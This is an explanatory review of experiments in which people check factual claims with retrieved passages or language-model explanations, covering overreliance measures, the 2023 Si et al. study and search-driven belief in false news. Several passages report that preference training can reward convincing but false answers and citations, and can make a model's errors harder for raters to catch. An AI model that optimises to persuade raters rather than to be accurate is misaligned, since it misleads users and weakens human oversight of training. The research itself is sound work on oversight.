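# Retrieved evidence and AI explanations as aids for people checking facts

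## What is tested and how the results are scored

In AI-assisted fact-checking, people use material from a search engine or a language model (a program that writes text in reply to text) to help them decide whether a claim is true. This material, called an *aid*, may be a paragraph from an encyclopedia or a model's opinion with its reasons. In experiments that compare aids, each person reads a claim or a sentence from an AI's answer, receives an aid or none, and judges whether the text is true. The researchers already know the correct answer, so they can count how often people reach it with each aid.

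Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave each participant 20 claims, half of them true. Participants judged each claim true or false, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and gave a reason in their own words. The researchers also recorded the time spent on each claim. Their main result was that model-written explanations are fast to read but mislead people when the model is wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had raters label sentences from the answers of Gemini, Google's language model, with options such as "Accurate", "Disputed" and "Unsupported". The researchers then reduced the labels to two, counting everything but "Accurate" as inaccurate, and scored "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer.

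Studies differ in what they mean by "unaided". Si and colleagues showed their unaided group only the claim, and that group got 59% right, where chance would give 50%. In the study by Jain and colleagues, unaided raters had no AI assistant but could search the web, and 75.1% of their ratings were correct. The claims also differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but an aid has to beat a higher baseline when the comparison group can search the web.

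### Why AI developers need these judgements

Companies that build language models use human ratings of factual accuracy to measure and train them. In one common training method, raters say which of two answers is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters regularly accept a certain kind of plausible falsehood, the training therefore rewards the language model for producing it.

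Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that searches the web. It rated 87.7% of the sentences in their test correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote among several unaided human raters. They still want people involved, partly because an AI that rates other AIs needs a person to check it too.

Two systems from 2021 and 2022 gave raters evidence along with the answer. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web through a text-only browser, copy out extracts, and write an answer that cited them as references. They collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, each with its own references, and trained their final reward model on some 16,000 of them. They reasoned that raters can judge whether a set of sources supports a claim much more easily than whether the claim is true, and are more likely to agree with each other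 about it. They also noted that raters found subtle fabrications hard to spot and that citations made the answers look more authoritative. They added that the training favoured references raters would find convincing, whether or not these reflected the evidence fairly.

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) describe a similar system, GopherCite, whose output they restricted so that every quotation matched its source word for word. Raters marked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. To count as support, the quotation had to convince the rater that the whole answer was true, and a rater who needed any further information had to say no. Even so, Menick and colleagues warned that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". An exact quotation can still come from an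 unreliable page or leave out a sentence that changes its meaning.

### One claim with each kind of aid

Suppose a rater must judge this invented claim: *The council closed Marl Bridge for repairs in 1911 and reopened it the same year.* The claim is false, and the model gets it wrong.

| Aid | What the rater sees |
|---|---|
| None | The claim alone |
| Retrieved passage | "In April 1911 the council shut Marl Bridge to replace its deck. The work took ten months, and the bridge reopened to the sound of a brass band." |
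| Verdict | "True." |
| Verdict with confidence score | "True. Confidence: 82%." |
| Explanation | "The claim is true. The council shut the bridge in April 1911 and the repairs took ten months, so the bridge reopened within the year." |
| Two-sided arguments | "True: the repairs took ten months, which is less than a year." Beside it: "False: ten months from April 1911 runs into February 1912." |
| A model to question | A chat window, where the rater might ask in which month the bridge reopened |

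A *retrieved passage* is text that a search system found and the rater sees word for word. In the table's example, the passage settles the claim, but only if the rater counts ten months on from April. A *verdict* is the AI's statement that the claim is true or false, and a *confidence score* is a number for how likely that verdict is to be right. An *explanation* gives reasons for the verdict. The one in the table includes the count that the rater would otherwise have to do, but gets it wrong by replacing "the same year" with "within the year". The error is easy to miss because the date and the length of the work are both accurate. With *two-sided arguments*, the rater sees the error next to its correction and has to choose between them.

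Experimenters often combine these aids, for instance by showing a passage with an explanation underneath. The source of an aid also matters. In WebGPT and GopherCite, the model being checked picked its own quotations, so one misreading could affect both the answer and the evidence for it. An *independent aid* comes from a source other than the model whose answer the rater is checking.

### Measuring reliance

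*Overreliance* is following the AI when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. *Error detection* is the share of wrong AI answers that people mark as wrong. On a true-or-false task, the simplest overreliance rate is 100% minus the error detection rate, so people who catch 30% of the wrong verdicts have an overreliance rate of 70%.

Researchers do not agree on that simple rate, however. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten judged reliance by final answers alone, ten by whether people changed their minds in the right direction, and two by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, explain that final answers alone do not prove reliance, because someone who accepts a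 wrong verdict from the AI may already have held the same mistaken belief.

One way to measure overreliance is to ask people for an answer before and after they see the aid. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts overreliance only when the first answer was right, the AI's advice was wrong and the person switched. Jain and colleagues instead compare raters who have the assistant with raters who don't, and call it overreliance when those with the assistant make more errors on the sentences it got wrong.

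The choice changes the numbers a good deal. Suppose the AI is wrong about 20 claims, and people working alone misjudge 8 of them. After seeing the AI's verdict, they misjudge 13, because they switch to the wrong answer on 6 they had right and correct 1 they had wrong.

- By final answers, overreliance is 13 out of 20, or 65%.
- By comparison with unaided work, it is 5 extra errors out of 20, or 25 percentage points.
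- By switches, it is 6 out of the 12 claims that people first had right, or 50%.

Asking participants for a first answer makes it possible to count switches, which looks like the most exact measure, but it can also change the behaviour under study. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to answer before seeing it. Participants gave a first answer in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Si and colleagues and Jain and colleagues instead gave participants the aid from the start.

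Reliance on passages is harder to measure because they contain no verdict to follow. Both teams therefore sorted the claims by whether the AI's verdict was right, even for people who never saw that verdict, and compared accuracy on the same claims. This comparison needs an unaided group to show how hard the claims are without help. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people with no aid were right on 61% of the claims that the model judged correctly and 49% of the others, so the model's errors probably fell on claims that were harder for everyone. Jain and colleagues caution that, in their own measure, a wrong verdict can come with sound evidence. A rater who reads that evidence well and reaches the right answer has rightly relied on part of the assistant's work.

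### Two accuracies behind one average

Later sections use this formula:

**accuracy = p × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)**

Here *p* is the AI's own accuracy, the share of claims on which its verdict is correct. When people judge the AI's verdicts, accuracy when the AI is wrong is the same thing as error detection. Take 100 invented claims, with the AI right on 80 of them, and two aids:

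| | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts that people accept | 72 of 80 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Wrong verdicts that people catch | 4 of 20 (20%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Correct judgements in all | 76 of 100 | 76 of 100 |

The two aids score the same in the bottom row, but people with Aid B catch three times as many errors as people with Aid A. They also reject more correct verdicts, 16 compared with 8. A developer who trained a model on these judgements would reward 16 false answers with Aid A and 8 with Aid B, but would penalise more true answers with Aid B.

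The average moves with *p* as well. If the percentages in the table hold and the AI's accuracy falls to 50%, Aid A gives 55% and Aid B gives 70%. If the AI's accuracy rises to 95%, Aid A gives 86.5% and Aid B only 79%. Two careful experiments could thus rank the same pair of aids in opposite orders simply because one of them showed people more AI errors. (The percentages may not hold, of course. People who meet many errors may grow suspicious.)

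*Complementary performance* means that people and AI together are more accurate than either alone. Neither aid in the table achieves it, because the AI alone scores 80, higher than people score with either aid. From that 80, people gain a point for every wrong verdict they catch and lose one for every right verdict they reject. They gain 4 points and lose 8 with Aid A, and gain 12 and lose 16 with Aid B. An accurate AI is hard to improve on because its right verdicts far outnumber its wrong ones, so people who doubt it even modestly lose more points than they gain, unless they doubt mostly the wrong verdicts.

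### How many AI errors an experiment contains

Fact-checking experiments often use a *between-subjects* design, in which each person works with one kind of aid and the researchers compare groups. Someone who has read the passage about Marl Bridge can no longer judge the claim as if they hadn't read it, and someone who has seen the model make a mistake may distrust its next explanation. Jain and colleagues divided their raters into ten separate pools, one of them unaided, so that nobody worked under two of these conditions. The drawback is that differences between people can be confused with differences between aids, so researchers need large groups to average out the differences between people.

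Having many participants does not make up for testing only a few AI errors. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested 208 people in three groups that differed in the type of explanation. Everyone saw both correct and incorrect AI verdicts, but there were only eight claims, and the AI was wrong on four of them. The results can therefore show quite precisely how often those four errors mislead people, but not whether other errors would do the same.

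Si and colleagues used 200 claims but had only 16 people for each aid. Their model was right on 78% of the claims, so a participant who judged 20 claims saw four or five wrong verdicts on average, and a single judgement could change that person's error detection score by 20 points or more. The standard deviation, a measure of how far individual scores lie from the group's average, was 12 to 15 points on claims the model got right and as much as 26 points on claims it got wrong. By a rough calculation, with 16 people in each group and a standard deviation of 24 points, two aids must differ by about 17 points in error detection for the difference to be statistically significant. On claims the model got right, a difference of about 10 points would be enough. A finding of "no significant difference" on the model's errors is therefore weak evidence that two aids are equally safe.

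Studies can capture more AI errors by testing more claims. Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences, of which their AI misjudged about 236. As models improve, more claims are needed to get the same number of errors. At 95% accuracy, 20 claims contain one error on average. Researchers can instead select claims so as to include more errors, but then *p* no longer matches what people meet in ordinary use, and only the two separate accuracies might still apply there. Even these may not apply well to newer models. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that errors become harder to notice as models improve, because the text around them grows more convincing. A detection rate measured on a 2023 model's errors may therefore overestimate how often people notice a current model's errors.

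## Retrieved passages against ChatGPT explanations: the 2023 experiment

Si and colleagues tested whether people check claims better by reading passages from Wikipedia or by reading ChatGPT's explanations based on those passages. In 2023 they recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research, and put 16 in each of five groups. One group saw only the claims. Each of the other four groups also saw one type of aid: the passages, an explanation, arguments for and against the claim, or the passages and an explanation together. They published the results in June 2024 at NAACL, a conference on language technology.

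The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset that Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues (2021) collected through a game. Google employees received a random Wikipedia page and wrote a true or false statement about it, trying to fool other players. Those players saw two statements, had to pick the false one before time ran out, and lost points for every piece of evidence they asked for. The game also showed writers which sentences an automatic search would find, to encourage them to avoid the page's wording. Si and colleagues used 200 of these claims, all of which take at least two Wikipedia sentences to check. People and models would probably both score higher on the more ordinary sentences in an AI's answer than on these claims.

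### How the researchers made each aid

For each claim, a search model called GTR-XXL picked the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. The paragraphs averaged 188 words, so a participant had nearly 1,900 words to look through, with keywords highlighted. For 81.5% of the claims, the ten paragraphs contained all the evidence needed.

To make the explanations, the researchers gave GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, the same ten paragraphs along with the claim. They asked it whether the claim was true according to the evidence and had it explain its answer in a short paragraph. GPT-3.5 reached the right verdict on 78.0% of the claims with the ten paragraphs and 59.5% without them. People scored 73% with the paragraphs and 59% with no aid, so the paragraphs helped the model somewhat more.

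People who read an explanation therefore depended on the same evidence as people who read the passages, but they saw only GPT-3.5's account of it. If GPT-3.5 overlooked or misread a sentence, they could not check the original.

For the two-sided arguments, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to use the paragraphs to explain why the claim was true and, in a separate request, why it was false. Participants saw the two explanations side by side, with no indication of which one GPT-3.5 would have chosen. The group with both passages and an explanation saw GPT-3.5's verdict and reasons, with citations to the paragraphs. GPT-3.5 also generated the citations, copying the format from an example in its instructions.

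### The same average in less than half the time

Participants judged 74% of claims correctly with an explanation and 73% with passages, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than the unaided group. People took 2.53 minutes per claim with passages and 1.01 minutes with an explanation. Reading all ten paragraphs at 250 words a minute would take about seven and a half minutes, so people with passages must have skimmed or stopped early.

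The explanation looked like the better aid based on the averages alone. Si and colleagues then sorted the claims by whether GPT-3.5's verdict was right.

| Aid | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided arguments | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

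People who saw an explanation followed it 65% of the time when it was wrong. On the same claims, people with no aid were wrong 51% of the time, so the explanations raised the error rate by 14 percentage points. The experiment didn't record people's answers before they saw the explanation, so it can't show how many switched from a right answer. People with explanations spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed a problem and slowed down.

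The passages did not help people much on the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong either. Their accuracy on these claims was 54%, close to chance and only five points above the unaided group. GPT-3.5 had made its errors when given the same ten paragraphs, so in many cases the evidence was probably missing or hard to interpret. Passages were less harmful than explanations mainly because they left people about as accurate as they would have been without help.

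When the explanation was right, people who saw it together with the passages kept its full benefit. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 43%, compared with 35% for the explanation alone, so they still followed the wrong verdict more often than not despite having the evidence on their screens. That was 11 points below the accuracy of people who saw only the passages. By the accuracy formula, the group with both would average about 77%, slightly above the passages-only group, but Si and colleagues found no significant advantage.

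Two-sided arguments raised accuracy on GPT-3.5's errors by 21 percentage points compared with the explanation, but lowered it by 14 points on the claims GPT-3.5 had judged correctly. Because GPT-3.5 judged far more claims correctly than incorrectly, average accuracy comes to about 69%. Compared with passages, two-sided arguments gave accuracy six points lower on the claims GPT-3.5 got right and two points higher on its errors, but with 16 people in each group, both differences are too small to be good evidence of a real effect.

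Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their mistakes, averaging above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong. People who had passages, with or without an explanation, were more confident than those who had only an explanation or two-sided arguments, whether they were right or wrong. A company that asked raters to flag judgements they were unsure about would miss many errors.

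### How people caught errors, and how they missed them

Si and colleagues sorted the participants' written reasons by hand. Among people who saw only an explanation and rejected it correctly, 40.7% had noticed that it contradicted itself.

One true claim stated that Charles Evans Hughes, an American judge, "shuffled off this mortal coil in Massachusetts" and was then buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labeled the claim false, but its explanation gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as a cemetery in the Bronx. The model had apparently failed to connect the claim's flowery wording with these facts. One participant wrote that the explanation "sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim" and marked the claim true.

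Here the explanation worked as evidence because it contained accurate facts that the reader could compare with the verdict. It would have misled more people if GPT-3.5 had changed the place of burial to fit its verdict. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) supports this reading. In its experiment, people followed wrong answers less often when the explanations contained inconsistencies.

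When participants also had the passages, they relied less on contradictions. Of those who correctly rejected a wrong explanation, 63.5% used information from the passages and 15.9% pointed to a contradiction. So some people checked the explanation against its source, but fewer than half of the judgements on wrong explanations were correct.

People who accepted wrong explanations often wrote that the explanations looked convincing, especially when they quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others wrote that they knew nothing about the subject and trusted ChatGPT. Personal knowledge sometimes misled people too. Among people who rejected a correct explanation, 46.4% had relied on personal knowledge or a guess. One false claim was that prisoners at Alcatraz could earn time in a music room, and a participant who had toured the prison believed they remembered this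 as true.

When people saw arguments for both sides, they mostly chose the side that seemed stronger. They gave this reason in 41.8% of the responses the researchers analysed. GPT-3.5's argument for the wrong side was often weak, which made the choice easy. For example, one true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. To argue that this was false, GPT-3.5 cited proposals for future missions as proof that more than one spacecraft had been there, and treated the known total of 14 moons as a contradiction of "more than 13".

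Sometimes GPT-3.5 did not argue for the assigned side. In 26.9% of the responses, participants wrote that both texts led to the same answer. For a false claim about the "only" verified original sled from *Citizen Kane*, both texts acknowledged that there had been more than one sled, although one began by calling the claim true. People could take such agreement as a sign that there was no good case for the other side.

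This sign disappears when the model invents a fact to support its case. Another false claim was that Joe Torre, the former manager of the New York Yankees, ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 wins. According to Si and colleagues, he ranks fifth. GPT-3.5 gave the correct rank when arguing that the claim was false, but repeated that he was third when arguing that it was true. It cited Wikipedia and gave the same number of wins both times. Participants without the retrieved passages could not check the rank, and some chose the wrong one.

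Two-sided arguments thus helped people in this experiment partly because GPT-3.5 could not defend a falsehood. A model that argues well for either side would give people fewer clues. Later tests of two-sided arguments had mixed results.

### How accurate the AI must be for explanations to win

The accuracy formula can show how explanations and passages would compare if the AI were right more or less often than GPT-3.5. With *p* again standing for the AI's own accuracy, the averages are:

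- **explanation: 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p)**
- **passages: 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)**

Compared with passages, explanations gain 8 points on claims where the AI is right and lose 19 points on claims where it is wrong. If *p* is the share of claims the AI gets right, the two averages are equal when 8*p* = 19(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 19/27, or about 70%. Above that level, explanations have the higher average.

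The next table applies the formula to five levels of AI accuracy. Its last two columns include only the mistakes people would make on claims the AI got wrong.

| AI accuracy | Average with explanation | Average with passages | Mistakes on AI errors per 1,000 claims, explanation | Mistakes on AI errors per 1,000 claims, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 67% | 325 | 230 |
| 70% | 71% | 72% | 195 | 138 |
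| 78% | 76% | 74% | 143 | 101 |
| 90% | 82% | 77% | 65 | 46 |
| 95% | 84% | 78% | 33 | 23 |

(At 78%, the formula gives averages slightly higher than the 74% and 73% that Si and colleagues measured. Each participant saw a random set of claims, so the share of wrong explanations varied from group to group.)

As the AI becomes more accurate, the average advantage of explanations grows because there are fewer errors for people to miss. But at every level of AI accuracy, people with explanations would make about 40% more mistakes when the AI is wrong than people with passages. Explanations from a 95% accurate model look clearly better for someone who wants as many correct judgements per hour as possible. The mistakes people make when the model is wrong matter more to a company training it, because they feed into the training.

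*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar result with a more general formula, which uses the accuracy of the person and of the AI, and the rates at which the person accepts right and wrong advice. When the AI is more accurate than the person, accepting its advice more readily can raise average accuracy even for people who are poor at telling right advice from wrong. A high average may therefore reflect little more than the AI's accuracy.

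In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people with explanations scored 74% and GPT-3.5's verdicts alone scored 78%, so people would have done better by copying every verdict. If the percentages in the five-aid table hold, people with explanations beat the AI alone only when its accuracy is below about 73%, and people with passages only when it is below about 72%. With a more accurate model, asking people to judge each claim lowers the average score, so the only reason to ask them is that they catch some of the model's errors.

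Explanations save enough time to hire more raters, but taking a majority vote would lower accuracy on the claims that the AI got wrong. Suppose three people read the same explanation, and each independently has the chance of being right that Si and colleagues measured. Their majority would be right on 95% of the claims that the AI judged correctly, but on only 28% of its errors, because the explanation would usually mislead most of them. Given how often GPT-3.5 was right, overall accuracy would rise to about 81%, for roughly three minutes of combined work per claim. These figures are only approximate, because real claims vary in difficulty.

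Si and colleagues suggest showing people the explanation when it is likely to be right and the passages when the explanation is likely to be wrong. By the formula, even a system that sorted the claims perfectly would reach only about 80% accuracy, two points above GPT-3.5 alone. This is because people shown the passages were right on just 54% of the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong.

### Whether people would still catch a third of the errors

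All these calculations assume that people catch the same share of errors however good the model is. With GPT-3.5, many people caught errors because the explanation contradicted itself, and a model that writes better would probably contradict itself less often when it is wrong.

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well raters could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones after reading its reasons. They used answers from seven models to questions in mathematics and general knowledge. The score gave equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a rater could not do well by accepting everything from an accurate model. The most accurate models tended to get some of the lowest scores, mainly because raters found their wrong answers harder to reject.

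Training for human preferences may contribute to this. Zhu and colleagues studied one small model, Tulu 3.1, at different stages of its training. They looked at wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that had seemed right before raters read the model's reasons. After the model had learned from example answers, raters who read its reasons caught 72% of these errors. After a further stage, in which it learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, they caught 60%.

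Nearly all of these raters were AI models. The human check involved 19 students and 40 mathematics problems. The students were right less often when they saw the reasons (81%) than when they saw only the answer (84%). The check supports using AI raters for mathematics, but it did not test whether people miss more errors in factual claims when the claims come from stronger models.

Suppose that people caught only 20% of the errors in a better model's explanations, and that the other three percentages in the formula stayed the same. The AI would then need to be 81% accurate, instead of 70%, for explanations to match passages. If it were 95% accurate, people would still do better on average with explanations (84% accuracy, against 78% with passages), because the AI would be wrong about so few claims. But of the 50 claims in every 1,000 that the AI got wrong, people would misjudge 40 with explanations,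 compared with 23 with passages. Average accuracy alone would barely show that people were catching fewer of the AI's errors.

### How firm the numbers are

Each group made 320 judgements, about 70 of them on claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong. The 35% accuracy with explanations on these claims is therefore about 25 correct judgements, compared with about 34 in the unaided group and 38 in the group with passages. The figures for people's reasons are also based on small numbers, with the 40.7% who noticed a contradiction amounting to about ten responses.

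Si and colleagues call a result significant when its p value is below 0.05. The p value is the chance of finding a difference at least that large if the aids were equal. They mention a correction for multiple comparisons, but the p values they print match uncorrected one-sided tests, which count only differences in one chosen direction. A two-sided test counts differences in both directions and roughly doubles the p value, and it is the safer choice when either aid could turn out better.

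Recalculating from the published averages and standard deviations with two-sided tests leaves some findings much stronger than others:

| Comparison | Difference | Approximate two-sided p value |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation faster than passages | 1.52 minutes per claim | 0.00002 |
| Explanation better than no aid, all claims | 15 points | 0.0003 |
| Two-sided arguments better than explanation, on AI errors | 21 points | 0.02 |
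| Passages better than explanation, on AI errors | 19 points | 0.03 |
| No aid better than explanation, on AI errors | 14 points | 0.10 |

The time saved and the overall benefit of explanations are beyond reasonable doubt for this task. The advantage of passages when the AI is wrong is fairly well supported, though a strict correction for multiple comparisons would raise its p-value above 0.05. The most striking finding, that a wrong explanation is worse than no help, may well be true, but it has the weakest support, and the data from these 32 people can't establish it.

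Si and colleagues write in their introduction that combining passages with an explanation significantly reduced overreliance. But the improvement was only 8 points, and a difference between groups of this size has to be about twice that to reach statistical significance. In their conclusion, they write that combining the two "does not help further".

The break-even point of 70% is also uncertain, because it depends on the 8 points that explanations gained over passages on claims the AI got right, and that difference isn't statistically significant either. If the true gain were 4 points, the break-even point would be 83%, and if the gain were 12 points, it would be 61%. The general pattern, that explanations overtake passages on average once the AI is accurate enough, is more reliable than the exact figure.

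A smaller problem is that Si and colleagues give the total number of judgements as 1,500, although 80 people judging 20 claims each make 1,600. This is probably an arithmetic slip and doesn't alter the percentages. They also say that time and accuracy were only weakly correlated, but among people given explanations the correlation was −0.54, so slower participants tended to be less accurate. With 16 people in the group and five groups to look at, this may be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that reading an explanation more slowly protects people from its errors.

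Some of the answers counted as GPT-3.5's errors may have been correct. When Eisenschlos and colleagues examined 50 claims that both people and models had misjudged, they found two with the wrong label and two more that lacked a necessary piece of evidence. If a true claim is labeled false, a model that calls it true is marked wrong, and so is everyone who agrees with it. GPT-3.5 misjudged 44 of the 200 claims, so at the same rate about two would have the wrong label, which would slightly exaggerate overreliance.

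The 44 errors cover a wide range of subjects, but all came from one version of GPT-3.5 in July and August 2023, and one kind of participant judged them. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a later comparison of explanations with retrieved passages, again found that explanations made people rely more on AI answers and catch fewer of the wrong ones.

People who know the subject may behave differently. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, watched 23 experienced trivia players compete in teams with AI systems, several of which were built on newer models such as GPT-4.1. (Jordan Boyd-Graber worked on this study, the 2023 experiment and FoolMeTwice.) On some questions, the players agreed on an answer and then saw suggestions from two AI systems, with explanations and confidence scores. They failed to adopt correct suggestions in 3.9% of cases and were misled by wrong ones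 in 1.7%, so they more often relied on the AI too little than too much. They knew more than the crowdworkers, but they had also already committed to an answer and could see when the two systems disagreed. They too trusted quotations, although quotations were not among the features that predicted whether the AI was right.

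## When the evidence itself is incomplete, irrelevant or misleading

In the 2023 experiment, retrieved passages did less harm than AI explanations when the AI was wrong. But people who rely on passages depend on what the search system finds. It may miss a sentence needed to check the claim, return irrelevant text, or return pages that repeat a falsehood. Researchers have tested misleading search results on thousands of people, but have studied missing or irrelevant passages much less.

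### When a needed sentence is missing

The FoolMeTwice dataset marks the Wikipedia sentences that settle each claim, so Si and colleagues could check how many of those sentences their search had found. The ten paragraphs it retrieved per claim contained all of the marked sentences for 163 of the 200 claims (81.5%), some for 23 and none for 14 (7%).

GPT-3.5's verdicts were right on 80.4% of the claims with complete evidence and 67.6% of the claims with incomplete evidence. Only 37 claims had incomplete evidence, so a gap this large would appear by chance roughly one time in eight. Even if the gap is real, it explains few of the model's mistakes. By these percentages, GPT-3.5 had all the evidence for about 32 of the 44 claims it got wrong, so its main problem was misreading evidence it had. If a perfect search had raised its accuracy on the other claims to 80.4%, its overall accuracy would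 have risen by only 2.4 points.

People did worse with incomplete evidence in all four groups that had an aid, and the drop was especially large in the two groups that saw passages. The unaided group showed no such drop, which suggests that the claims were not simply harder to guess. But each group made only about 60 judgements on these claims, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Even when the retrieved evidence was complete, participants did not necessarily see all of it. The screen showed only the top-ranked paragraph in full, and participants had to click to open the other nine. The instructions also discouraged them from searching the web, so they had no good way to find missing information.

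One participant had both the passages and GPT-3.5's explanation when checking the false claim that the Bee Gees "went on tour eleven times". The participant wrote that the articles mentioned "a couple tours" but not eleven. They had found nothing that contradicted the number, and they marked the claim true. GPT-3.5's explanation had listed nine tours and concluded that the evidence did not support the claim. The researchers counted that conclusion as a correct verdict of "false".

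The evidence didn't settle the claim, and the participant and GPT-3.5 reached opposite verdicts. A list of nine tours doesn't rule out two more unless the list is complete, and GPT-3.5's explanation was only that the evidence didn't allow the conclusion. If the band had toured eleven times, the same explanation would have counted as an error and the participant's guess as a success. A true-or-false score therefore can't distinguish a sound reading of incomplete evidence from a lucky guess. The problem is worst for claims about totals, or claims with words such as "only" or "never", because checking them requires a complete record.

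Of the responses that rejected a correct explanation in the group with passages and explanations, 28.6% (probably about ten) came from people who had too little evidence and guessed, and another 38.1% came from people who misread the evidence.

### When the passages are off the subject

Few experiments give people irrelevant passages while they judge claims. More studies test how language models handle such passages, but a model's mistakes don't show what a human reader would do. Si and colleagues' study came close, because their search found none of the needed sentences for 14 claims, but they did not report people's accuracy on those claims separately.

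*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest direct test. In the study, 303 people asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to web pages that a search engine had matched to the answer, while others saw citations taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

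Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Ding and colleagues write that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Participants moved the mouse over a citation, which revealed its web address, for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any. When they checked random citations, their trust averaged 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations.

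Irrelevant sources may therefore mislead mainly people who never look at them. But the experiment measured trust and did not score the answers for accuracy, so higher trust was not necessarily a mistake. Participants also saw web addresses rather than passages, and irrelevance is probably easier to notice when the text is shown. The comparison of no, one and five citations treats each participant's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

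### When search results support a falsehood

People trying to spot false news are often advised to search online for other reports of the same story. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested this advice in five experiments in the United States and found that searching made people more likely to believe false articles (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, 2023).

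The researchers chose popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites and sent most of them to participants within two or three days of publication. A panel of professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and the researchers treated the panel's most common verdict as the correct answer. Participants could rate an article's central claim as true, as false or misleading, or as "could not determine". The table gives the results for articles that the fact-checkers called false or misleading.

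| Study | When people saw the articles | Comparison | Articles | Rise in "true" ratings after searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within 48 hours of publication | Separate groups | 13 | 5.7 points |
| 2 | Within 48 hours | Same people before and after searching | 33 | 7.1 points |
| 3 | At least three months later | Same people before and after searching | The 33 from study 2 | 6.6 points |
| 4 | Within 72 hours, Covid-19 articles only | Same people before and after searching | 13 | 6.7 points |
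| 5 | Within 72 hours, searching with Google | Separate groups | 17 | 10.7 points |

In study 1, the share of people who believed a false article rose from about 30% to about 36%. In study 2, 17.6% of those who had first correctly rated a false article changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed to "false or misleading". Study 3 tested whether the effect would fade once fact-checkers and reliable newspapers had had time to respond, but it was nearly as large months later.

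Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in study 1 and 15 points in study 5. In these two studies, people who searched were more likely to believe articles in general, so the effect on their overall accuracy would depend on how many of the articles they saw were true. In studies 2 and 4, where people had already given an answer, searching raised belief in false articles but had no statistically significant effect on belief in true ones.

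### Poor results and the words that produce them

In study 5, a browser plug-in recorded the first ten Google results that people saw. Aslett and colleagues used scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists grade news sites from 0 to 100, and counted sites scoring below 60 as unreliable. Among people searching about false articles, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% of those searching about true ones.

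People who saw unreliable sites in at least a tenth of their results were more likely to believe a false article than people who had not searched, but those who saw only sites scoring above 85 were not. When the researchers split all the searches into four groups by average source quality, belief rose only in the lower two.

Aslett and colleagues attribute this to *data voids*, which are topics or phrases for which a search engine has little reliable material to return. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of Covid lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with none of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered". Reliable outlets had written about famine, but they had little reason to use the article's phrase.

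About 9% of searches consisted of the article's headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Some of the difference arose because Google returned the article itself, but the figures were still 57% and 18% when it was excluded. People with lower digital literacy (less skill and familiarity with the internet) were more likely to search this way and to see unreliable results. People whose politics matched the article's slant may also have seen somewhat more unreliable results, but that difference was not statistically significant.

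This doesn't prove that the poor results caused the false beliefs, because people choose their own search words, and someone inclined to believe an article may choose words closer to the article's.

In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025), Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues reanalysed the 765 searches from study 5 after which people made a clear judgement about a misleading article. People who recognised the article as misleading had searched slightly more often (1.82 searches on average, against 1.53), used fewer words from the headline, and seen results with a higher average NewsGuard score (87 against 83). Elsweiler and colleagues conclude that the problem is how people search, not searching itself. Their reanalysis can't rule out that people who already doubted an article searched more sceptically. The paper also cites earlier work in which search results slanted towards a wrong answer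 made people less likely to answer a question correctly, which supports the view that bad results mislead people.

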